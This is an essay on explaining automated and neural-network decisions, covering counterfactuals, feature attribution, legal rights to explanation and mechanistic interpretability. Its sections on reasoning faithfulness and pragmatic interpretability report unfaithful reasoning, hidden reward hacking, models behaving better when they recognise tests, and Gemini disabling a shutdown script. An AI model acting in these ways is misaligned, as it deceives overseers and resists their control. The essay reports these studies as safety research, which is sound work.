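An applicant with an income of 30 and debt of 12 scores 6, and the lender refuses him. He would have got the loan with debt of 10 or an income of 34, because either would have raised his score to exactly 10. He learns from those two facts why he was refused and what he could do about it. They would be just as true and useful if the same decisions came from a network with a billion weights that nobody could follow.

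Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, favourable or not. They define such an explanation as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had had other stated values and everything else had stayed the same. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic. For example, a loan applicant who learns that a debt of 10 would have been low enough for approval may notice that he owes only 9 and that the lender's records are wrong.

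By Woodward's standards, an account that correctly answers what-if questions about a decision is a causal explanation, even if it leaves out the steps between the input and the output.

To find counterfactuals, Wachter and colleagues hold the model's weights fixed, unlike in training, and adjust the input until the output reaches the desired value, with a penalty for moving far from the person's real details. They measure distance by dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If income typically varies by 8 and debt by 2, raising the applicant's income by 4 counts as 4/8 = 0.5, and cutting his debt by 2 counts as 2/2 = 1. Raising income by 2 and cutting debt by 1 counts as 0.75, so the nearest of these counterfactuals is the one that changes only income. This measure tends to favour changes to only a few variables,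 which are easier to explain to people.

The nearest counterfactual may not be the most useful. This applicant might be able to pay off some debt but not to get a raise. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals, chosen to suit their circumstances. Van Fraassen would expect the choice among them to depend on context, but whether each counterfactual is true depends only on the model.

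### What counterfactuals leave out

Suppose another lender's model subtracts the debt in two steps. It starts with 30, subtracts 12 to get 18, and subtracts 12 again to get 6. It gives every applicant the same score as the model that doubles the debt, so every counterfactual that is true of one model is true of the other. The counterfactuals explain the refusal without showing which mechanism produced it.

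A defender of counterfactuals can reply that they shouldn't. Both lenders refused the applicant because he owed too much for his income, and the number of subtractions made no difference to that. This seems right for the applicant, but an engineer who maintains the system needs to know more. The two-step model reads the debt twice. If the second reading fails and returns zero, the score rises to 18 and the model approves the loan, whereas the doubling model has no second reading to fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* counts it as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations that they identify the parts responsible for a behaviour and so show how someone might change or control it.

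Counterfactuals can also leave out facts that matter to the person affected. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce models biased against black students. For each of five students, they found the smallest change that would give an average predicted grade. A black student with an exam score of 28 would have needed a score of 33.5 and to be white. A white student with an exam score of 18.3 would have needed only a score of 34.9. None of the white students' counterfactuals mentioned race, so a white student who read hers would not learn from it that the model used race.

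Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, it shows that the model's treatment of that person depended on race, but a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistics are better for uncovering bias than explanations of individual decisions.

We could fill this gap without looking inside the model, by changing only the student's race and running the model again. But someone has to think to test race. A mechanist will say that an auditor who doesn't know how a model works also doesn't know which of the many possible changes to try.

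Images raise a further problem. Researchers had already used the same kind of search to find adversarial perturbations, changes to an image that people can barely see but that make a network classify it differently. Such a change is a near counterfactual, but knowing it would not help anyone understand the classification. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual must describe a case that is realistic as well as nearby, and that defining "realistic" for images would take more research.

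### Feature attribution

Feature attribution methods score each input by how much it contributed to an output. ("Feature" here means an input variable, such as debt, not a pattern of activation inside the network.) Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case being explained with a baseline, such as the average applicant.

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 40 and debt of 10, and so scores 20. The refused applicant scores 6, which is 14 points lower. SHAP attributes −10 to his income, which is 10 below average, and −4 to his debt, which is 2 above average and counts double. The attributions add up to the whole difference, a property called completeness.

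If the average applicant instead had an income of 30 and debt of 5, the average score would still be 20, but SHAP would attribute nothing to income and −14 to debt. A reader might conclude that income made no difference, though an income of 34 would have got the applicant his loan. Someone who knows the averages can usually work out the weights of a rule this simple, but generally not those of a network. Here, dividing −14 by the 7 thousand of extra debt gives the weight on debt, −2.

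Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such inferences can go badly wrong. If two models use only income, and the baseline is a single applicant with an income of 20, completeness requires each model's attribution for an applicant with an income of 30 to equal its output at 30 minus its output at 20.

| Income | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
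| Output of model A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Output of model B | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Both models give the applicant an attribution of zero. Yet a slightly higher income would raise his score under model A and lower it under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Pick any behaviour for the model near the applicant and any attribution, and a sufficiently flexible class of models will contain one that has both, because one can bend the model's output elsewhere until the sum comes out right. Now suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether the output is falling. Let the specificity be her guaranteed chance of correctly saying that it is not falling, and the sensitivity her guaranteed chance of detecting a fall. Then

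> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

She could do as well by tossing a coin. The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear. A linear method treats each input on its own when the model adds up a separate function of each input. The theorem also requires the baseline to include cases some way from the applicant. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the result to apply.

These are worst-case guarantees, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and comparing the attributions with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as taking its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did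 much better than guessing on images.

Correlated inputs cause another difficulty. Suppose a lender records both monthly salary and yearly income, which carry nearly the same information. Training the model twice may produce two equally accurate models, one that relies mostly on salary and another that relies mostly on income. A ranking of the inputs that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it cannot be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases ("complete" means roughly that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order). This matters most to someone who wants to learn which factors predict repayment in general. An applicant who was refused by one particular model needs an account that is faithful to that model, but does not need it to be stable.

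Neither result shows that anyone has to look inside the network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. Their example is a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a real effect of the watermark more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms.

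However, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which gives the mechanist a good reply. Anyone who can read the weights can tell at once that an input with a zero weight, like the reference number in the toy network, never matters, while someone who could only run the network would have to try one value after another.

### Rudin on models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop building opaque models for important decisions and explaining them afterwards. She argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, it would give the same outputs and could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody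 affected can tell whether theirs is wrong.

Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, readable models are no less accurate than others on data whose variables already have clear meanings, such as age or debt. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A rule that a computer found in data from Florida is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years only for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Rudin expects such rules to exist because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple.

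This is a strong argument about lending and sentencing, but it doesn't show that mechanisms are unnecessary. People can trust the rule about arrests because they can read the whole mechanism. Rudin objects to reconstructing a mechanism after training when one could have chosen a readable model at the start. Her evidence about accuracy comes mainly from tabular data with meaningful variables, and it doesn't show that a short list of rules could do what a language model does.

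Her argument about faithfulness also applies to attribution graphs, since they describe a substitute network that matches the original only imperfectly. But an explanation can be true without reproducing every output, because leaving something out doesn't make it false. "He was refused because debt counts double and he had too much of it" is a true account of the lender's decision, though nobody could use it to replace the model.

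### Sullivan on the link between model and world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that when scientists use an opaque model to understand something in the world, such as a disease, the main obstacle is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows how mild preferences about one's neighbours can divide a whole neighbourhood. We could know every line of a program that runs the model and still need evidence about real cities to find out whether they became segregated in this way.

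Sullivan applies the same reasoning to neural networks. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that classifies photographs of moles can add to their understanding even if they can't follow how it works. Another network was supposed to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. There was little independent evidence for the proposed link between facial structure and orientation, and examining the network's weights would not have supplied any.

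Sullivan's point also applies to the lender. The applicant can see from the rule that debt counts double, but he can't learn from it whether people with twice as much debt really are so much less likely to repay.

A mechanist can accept all this and reply that the applicant wants to know why the model refused him, which evidence about other people's repayments does not answer. Knowing that a link exists also doesn't show that the model uses it. Narla and colleagues reported in 2018 that a skin cancer classifier was more likely to call a mole malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, presumably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The link between appearance and cancer was well established, but the classifier was partly relying on the ruler.

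Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart make the related objection in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that Sullivan's claim holds for a weak sense of understanding but not when understanding requires an explanation. This seems right, though it doesn't follow that an explanation has to trace the network's internal steps. One could discover the network's reliance on rulers by adding rulers to photographs, provided one already suspected that rulers mattered.

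### Asking the model for its reasons

People usually explain a decision, such as rejecting a loan application, by giving their reasons, without anyone examining their neurons. Language models can generate reasons too, and some, called reasoning models, generate long chains of working before the answer. If the working really leads to the answer, it is an explanation that anyone can read.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models give faithful accounts of their reasoning. They gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a hint implying that the model had obtained the answer without authorisation. If a model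 switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably made the difference, and a faithful account of the model's reasoning would mention it.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and R1 in 39 per cent. When the hint involved misconduct, the rates were 20 and 29 per cent. Working that left out the hint was longer on average than working that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded only correct answers to difficult problems made the working more faithful at first, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

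Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks with a planted scoring flaw that rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six versions of the experiment they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

These questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to write anything down to use the hint. When a task is too hard for a model to do without written working, the working is more likely to be among the causes of the answer. A stated reason still needs checking, as Haiku's false account of how it added numbers showed. Anthropic's revised explanation of the 2026 incidents suggests that this is also true of later models.

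The evidence against stated reasons is only partly evidence for mechanistic explanation. Chen and colleagues exposed the unmentioned hints by changing the question and comparing answers, without looking inside the models. Their experiment shows that the hint made a difference, but not how the model used it.

### Law-like theories of deep learning

Some researchers hope to explain neural networks as physicists explain gases, with general laws about large numbers of parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging and call it "learning mechanics". It would predict averages and other broad quantities, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows. It would also describe how training changes the weights, much as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects.

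A toy example shows what such an explanation might look like. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its error is lowest when w = 3, and the error at any other value is 2(w − 3)². The slope of the error is then 4(w − 3). At each step, training subtracts the slope multiplied by a number r, called the learning rate, so

> new distance from 3 = (1 − 4r) × old distance

With r = 0.1, each step shrinks the distance to 0.6 of its previous value, and training succeeds. With r = 0.6, the multiplier is −1.4, so each step overshoots and leaves the weight further away. Training fails whenever r is greater than 0.5. This explanation of why a training run failed doesn't describe anything the model had learned, and the same reasoning applies to any model with an error curve of this shape.

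Explanations like this would partly answer the developer's question about why training produced the model it did, but they are not much help to a refused applicant. A law might predict that 3 per cent of a lender's decisions will be mistaken, but not which ones. Simon and colleagues say the theory should not aim to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. They see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology, and they expect each to help the other.

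Such theories also rely on causes. Simon and colleagues want to derive their laws from the equations of training, which describe how the data and the learning rate change the weights. The explanation of the failed run is causal in this sense, since a lower learning rate would have prevented the failure.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that this was not a legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), now the leading case, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does give people a right to an explanation.

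A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain personal data, but the information it provided suggested that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated. If it says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

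The court added that it could be sufficient to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The lender in the example could probably satisfy this by telling the applicant that debt of 10 or an income of 34 would have been enough, without saying whether its model doubles the debt or subtracts it twice. But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about the decision if the model worked differently, so a lender could not safely rely on the reasons a language model gives for its own output.

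According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so a refused borrower could have this right.

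Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed several of the Act's provisions that July, but Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. The rules for classifying these systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether a refused borrower can rely on it before then. The GDPR right does not depend on that classification.

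## How much of the workings an explanation must contain

In the Austrian credit case, the Court of Justice required an explanation that was both accurate and easy to follow. A lender with a short scoring rule can easily give one. With a large network, the two requirements may conflict, because any account short enough to follow leaves out most of what the network did. How serious the conflict is depends on what an explanation is and how much of a mechanism it has to include.

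### The mechanism, or an account of it

According to Illari (2013), the terms of the dispute between the ontic and epistemic conceptions of explanation come from Salmon. In 1984 he classed Hempel's derivations from laws as epistemic because they are representations meant to make something understood. Salmon himself held the ontic conception, on which explanations are part of the world and consist in how a thing fits into natural patterns, usually causal ones.

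Craver makes the claim stronger. He points out that people use "explain" in several senses: a teacher explains the nerve impulse to a class, Hodgkin and Huxley's equations explain it, and the flow of sodium and potassium through the membrane explains it. Craver takes the last sense as basic, because the flow of ions determines whether the lesson and the equations are any good. On his view, nerve impulses had an explanation for hundreds of millions of years before anyone gave it.

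Bechtel and Abrahamsen think this confuses an explanation with what it is about. A mechanism only operates, and scientists explain it by describing or simulating its parts and working out how they would behave together. Bernstein's account of the nerve impulse was an explanation, though a mistaken one, and it can't have been a mechanism in the world because no nerve works that way. Cory Wright, who also defends the epistemic conception, regards talk of ions "explaining" a spike as a loose way of saying that they produce it.

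Models with public weights are a good test of both views. If one refuses a harmless request, the ontic conception, read literally, implies that everyone with a copy already has the explanation of the refusal, although nobody understands it. Craver can reasonably reply that a patient brings the explanation of her fever into the consulting room, and the doctor still has to find it. He can add that only the relevant parts of a mechanism belong to the explanation, and a file of weights doesn't show which parts are relevant.

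Suppose researchers trace a model's refusal to forty million weights. On the ontic conception, they have found the explanation. For Bechtel, they haven't explained the refusal until someone turns the list of weights into an account that a person can reason with, and most people who ask about a machine's decision would probably agree with him.

The epistemic conception has the opposite weakness, because being easy to follow is no evidence that an account is true. Haiku's story about carrying the 1 made its arithmetic easy to understand, but it was false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several standard methods produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks whose weights are still random. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got apparent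 brain responses through a statistical error.)

Illari argues that Bechtel and Craver both accept two requirements on a good explanation: it must describe what really produces the phenomenon, and people must be able to understand and use it. In Illari's view, neither requirement is more fundamental. This seems right, and it makes the dispute over the word "explanation" much less important. But accepting both requirements doesn't guarantee that a single account can meet them. For a large network, whether one can depends on how much detail the first requirement demands.

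### Hodgkin and Huxley's missing gates

Mechanists and their critics have fought over detail mostly by way of the 1952 equations for the nerve impulse. Hodgkin and Huxley described how easily potassium crosses the membrane with

> g = G × n⁴

Here G is the conductance with every gate open, and n is a number between 0 and 1 that rises some time after the voltage does. At rest n is about 0.32, which gives 1 per cent of the full conductance. If n climbs to 0.75, the conductance reaches 32 per cent. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power because it fitted their measurements. They said that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but not by enough to justify the complication. The fourth power would make sense if each gate had four particles that all had to be in place before it opened, and n were the chance that any one of them was in place. But they warned readers not to treat the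 success of the equations as evidence for the particles.

The equations do not specify what the gates are or what moves them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver therefore calls the model a "mechanism sketch" and considers it deficient as an explanation.

Arnon Levy answers that leaving the molecules out of the model was deliberate. A nerve fibre has many channels that each open and close abruptly, and the smooth rise in conductance is their combined effect. The spike depends on that combined effect, so a model of the spike can leave out the behaviour of individual channels.

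Levy and Bechtel argue more generally for abstraction, using patterns of connection that recur in living cells. In one version of a pattern called the feedforward loop, substance A acts on C directly and also causes the cell to make B, and C switches on only when A and B are both present. If B takes ten minutes to build up, a five-minute signal from A does not switch C on, while a thirty-minute signal switches it on for the last twenty minutes. The loop filters out brief signals whatever the three substances are, and describing their chemistry in detail would make this harder to see.

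Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku's two routes from Dallas to Austin, one direct and one by way of Texas, form the same pattern. In an attribution graph, however, the influences of the two routes add up, so the direct route contributes even when the other is inactive, and the loop need not filter anything. Abstraction can help, but an explanation that gave only the pattern of connections would omit a detail that matters, namely whether the loop filters or just adds.

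Craver can accept this. In 2020 he and David Kaplan replied to the critics that mechanists want more *relevant* detail, and that relevance depends on a contrast. To explain why the voltage rises well above zero rather than stopping there, as Bernstein expected, we need the sodium concentrations and the timing of the sodium gates, but not the shape of any protein. To explain why pufferfish poison abolishes the spike, the shape of the channel matters a good deal. *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver also denies ever holding that more detail is always better, since he had acknowledged that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy.

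The lender's toy network illustrates the reply. With neuron A at 1, the applicant's score is 2.5 − 3B, so the lender would have refused him at any value of B above about 0.83. B's exact value of 1 therefore adds nothing to an explanation of why he was refused rather than approved. Strevens's procedure would give the same result. The exact value does matter when explaining why he scored −0.5 rather than −0.4.

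An explanation of the spike can stop at the gates, even though the gates depend on charged segments of protein, and those segments depend on further details, down to physics. If a different molecule opened and closed at the same voltages and speeds, the spike would be the same, so whatever lies below the gates affects the spike only through their timing. Hodgkin and Huxley had measured that timing, so their model explains the spike better than Craver allowed, even though it does not explain the gates.

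The principle that only relevant detail counts is hard to dispute. But it does not imply that the relevant detail will be short enough to read, or that anyone will know how to find it.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied what happens when researchers have every detail of a system but don't know which ones matter. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and chose three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

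Jonas and Kording disabled each of a chip's transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 included some whose loss stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. These transistors make up general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding, which the games use differently, so none of them is specific to one game. A neuroscientist who got a similar result from a brain might wrongly conclude that some of its parts were dedicated to a single task. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of a point on the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it.

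Each of these ablations gave a true answer to a what-if question, since Donkey Kong would not have started without that transistor. A long list of difference-makers can therefore be accurate and still leave a person with no idea how the system works.

Engineers understand the 6502 very well, so the study does not show that the chip lacks an intelligible mechanism. Engineers describe the chip in levels, where transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and storage registers, and these carry out instructions. At each level they can ignore nearly everything below. This supports both Levy and Bechtel's view of the value of abstraction and the mechanists, since every level describes parts and what they do. But the chip has these levels because its designers built them in, and nobody did that for a trained network.

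### What attribution graphs leave out

Anthropic's attribution graphs are an attempt to find a readable layer in a language model. Lindsey and colleagues give a rough estimate that the method provides satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and even then they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one of their best-known examples, Haiku chose the rhyming word that would end a line of verse before it began writing the line. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The other half may have involved no planning, or the method may have missed it.

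Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons in a small 18-layer test model with the best set of features they had trained, then compared the next word favoured by the original model with the one favoured using the features alone. The two agreed half the time, in a test limited to words that the original model had predicted correctly but without great confidence. In a graph, correction terms make up the difference. No arrows lead into a correction term, so a researcher tracing a decision backwards can't explain anything beyond that point.

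After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, which researchers then condense into a small diagram. Some omissions are harmless. Lindsey and colleagues describe many features as "boring". When the model does a sum, for instance, some features indicate only that the text involves numbers, and others make the answer more likely to be a number. The model needs these features, but by Craver and Kaplan's standard they don't belong in an explanation of why it answered 95 and not 94.

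The correction terms differ because nobody can tell whether their contents are relevant. A graph with large corrections could include everything that mattered to the decision or miss the most important part.

### The cost of finding what is relevant

Sorting the relevant parts from the rest may also take too long. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads allow 2¹⁴⁴ possible circuits, or about 2 × 10⁴³, and no computer could try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many circuit-finding tasks are intractable for plain layered networks, including finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a given behaviour. Unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, any method, however clever, will take impractically long on some networks. Many of these tasks stay hard even if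 one limits the size of the network or the circuit, or accepts an approximate answer.

It is easy to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour if the circuit may include unnecessary components. One can start with no components and add them in any order until the circuit works. With 144 heads this takes at most 144 tests. The last head added must be necessary to the circuit, since the circuit failed without it, but almost all the others may be unnecessary. Craver and Kaplan ask that an explanation contain only what it needs, and finding a circuit that meets this requirement takes much more computation.

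These proofs concern the worst case, and training may produce networks that are much easier to search. Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by following one clue after another, without an exhaustive search, but this left them unable to show that no smaller circuit would do. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated searches with provable guarantees about the circuits they find. The proofs are a reason to doubt that researchers can routinely find a smallest circuit, or know when they have, but not to doubt that one exists.

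### Summarising a terabyte

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is misconceived. Complex systems such as brains and the weather do not reduce to a few simple parts, they argue, and nobody should expect to compress a terabyte-sized model into something a person can grasp. They would rather start from a model's large-scale properties and work down, much as psychologists study the mind without first mapping the brain's neurons.

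A terabyte can hold the text of more than a million novels, so the size of a terabyte-scale model is a very persuasive argument against explaining all of it, but a weaker one against explaining particular behaviours. Much of what a language model stores is presumably arbitrary fact, such as which city is the capital of which state. An explanation can describe how the model looks up a capital without listing all fifty, even though no theory will shorten the list itself.

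Mechanisms also exist at many levels. In a hurricane, warm sea water evaporates, and the moist air rises and cools. The vapour condenses, which releases heat and makes the air rise faster. Surface pressure drops, and wind brings in more moist air. This mechanism has parts and an organisation, and we can describe it without mentioning individual molecules. It explains why hurricanes weaken over land, where they lose their supply of warm water. So when Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from large-scale properties, they may be recommending a search for larger mechanisms.

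A coarse account of a hurricane's mechanism does not explain why the storm hit one town and spared the next. Similarly, a coarse account of a lender's model could be enough for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats debt, but not for an applicant who was refused because of a small quirk in the weights.

### Two laboratories change course

Researchers who had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely have been moving towards more modest goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, that it had given up that ambition to work on problems with measurable results. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing methods struggled when large models reasoned at length and acted over many steps, which is the behaviour that now matters most. The team had spent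 much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which, like Anthropic's substitute networks, re-express activations as a larger set of features. It found that the autoencoders' errors "show no signs of going away". Its prediction that detectors built from such features would cope better with unfamiliar data also turned out to be mostly false.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) draws on an example from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misconduct had dropped to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activation associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate of misconduct rose to about 8 per cent. They had a very incomplete understanding of the model's workings, and the more elaborate features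 did no better than the simple pattern.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had been warned of a shutdown and sometimes disabled the shutdown script while solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team could therefore establish that the confusion was a difference-maker without examining the model's internals or identifying a mechanism.

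Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic this December. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons differ slightly from Google DeepMind's. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic expects to learn less from what they write and to rely more on evidence from their activations. It also has to investigate incidents such as the cyberattacks of 2026 and explain them to the public.

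*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of Anthropic's methods for putting activations into words. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only the accuracy of the rebuilt activation, so it does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions do well on the epistemic requirement, but researchers have to check the ontic one separately. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique posted on an online forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description. It also raises the concern that judging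 research by results on practical tasks will favour whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it improves understanding.

The two changes of aim are good evidence that complete reverse-engineering is beyond current methods, since both teams had every reason to want it to work. But they are poor evidence that it is impossible, because both teams were deciding how to spend the next few years, and Google DeepMind's team says the ambitious goal might succeed with more time and money. Cammarata does not share their pessimism, and argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the outlook is much better than many researchers had feared.

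The changes also don't show that explanations can do without mechanisms. Google DeepMind's team thinks networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team's successes came from the legible part. If this is right, partial mechanistic explanations will often be available but complete ones will not, and an explanation that covers only the legible part will sometimes be wrong about a particular case.

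### Predicting interventions nobody has tried

Google DeepMind's team proposes testing whether an explanation reflects real understanding by using it to predict the result of a new experiment. For example, researchers had claimed that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it did.

This test can also measure how much detail an explanation needs. Together, the toy network's weights imply a short rule: the lender refuses anyone with an income above about £3,300 if their debts exceed £1,000 plus 70 per cent of their income. The rule correctly predicts the effect of any change to such an applicant's income or debts, so it contains all the detail he needs. An engineer who wants to repair the network needs a longer account, because the rule doesn't mention neuron B and so doesn't predict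 that setting B to zero would get the applicant the loan.

An explanation can pass one such test and still leave out most of what influenced the decision. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the supposed quirks of reward models, which score answers automatically during training. One supposed quirk was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". A short explanation is that it was trying to please the reward models, and suppressing the features related to them did change the answer to "vegetables". But the graph showed that the influence through these features was weak, and that features for things like herbs, which are active in all sorts of recipes, pushed the answer more strongly towards chocolate. The short explanation gives no reason to expect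 that suppressing the herb features would matter, whereas the graph does.

A fairer test would have one group write accounts of the same behaviour at several lengths, and another group choose the interventions without seeing the accounts. As a control, the first group could also write accounts of a network with random weights. If a one-page account predicted nearly all the results, what it left out would be irrelevant to those interventions, and the mechanists would have the kind of explanation they want. If better predictions kept requiring longer accounts, up to nearly the length of the weights, Hendrycks and Hiscott would be right about that behaviour.

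How much of the workings an explanation must contain will probably differ from one behaviour to another. The account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 takes only a few sentences and has correctly predicted the results of some interventions. Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident makes no comparable predictions about what changing the activations would do.

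## Whether trained networks divide into intelligible parts

The parts in the account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, such as the "6 and 9" feature, come from the substitute network, not Haiku itself. This should make a mechanist a little uneasy, because a feature might belong only to the substitute, whereas sodium channels are in the nerve cell whether or not anyone models it. Researchers accepted substitutes because for years most of them thought that the network's own neurons made no sense. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued that this had been a mistake.

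### Why neurons looked like the wrong parts

In the lender's toy network, neuron B activates only when debts exceed half of income. Neurons in trained networks often look less tidy. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in an image model that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. If it contributed to a decision, its activation alone would not show whether the network had detected a cat or a car.

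The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs in more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own *combination* of activations. Two neurons can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

> feature 1: (1, 0)  
> feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)  
> feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is neuron 1's activation and the second is neuron 2's. Activations can be negative here, as in many recent language models. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's own pair of numbers, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature 2 is present, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The check for feature 2 gives 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1, and the other two checks give zero. So the later layer can recover any of the three features, although neuron 1 responds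 to all of them.

This method fails when features occur together. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the check for each of them gives only 0.5. When all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and none of the features can be detected.

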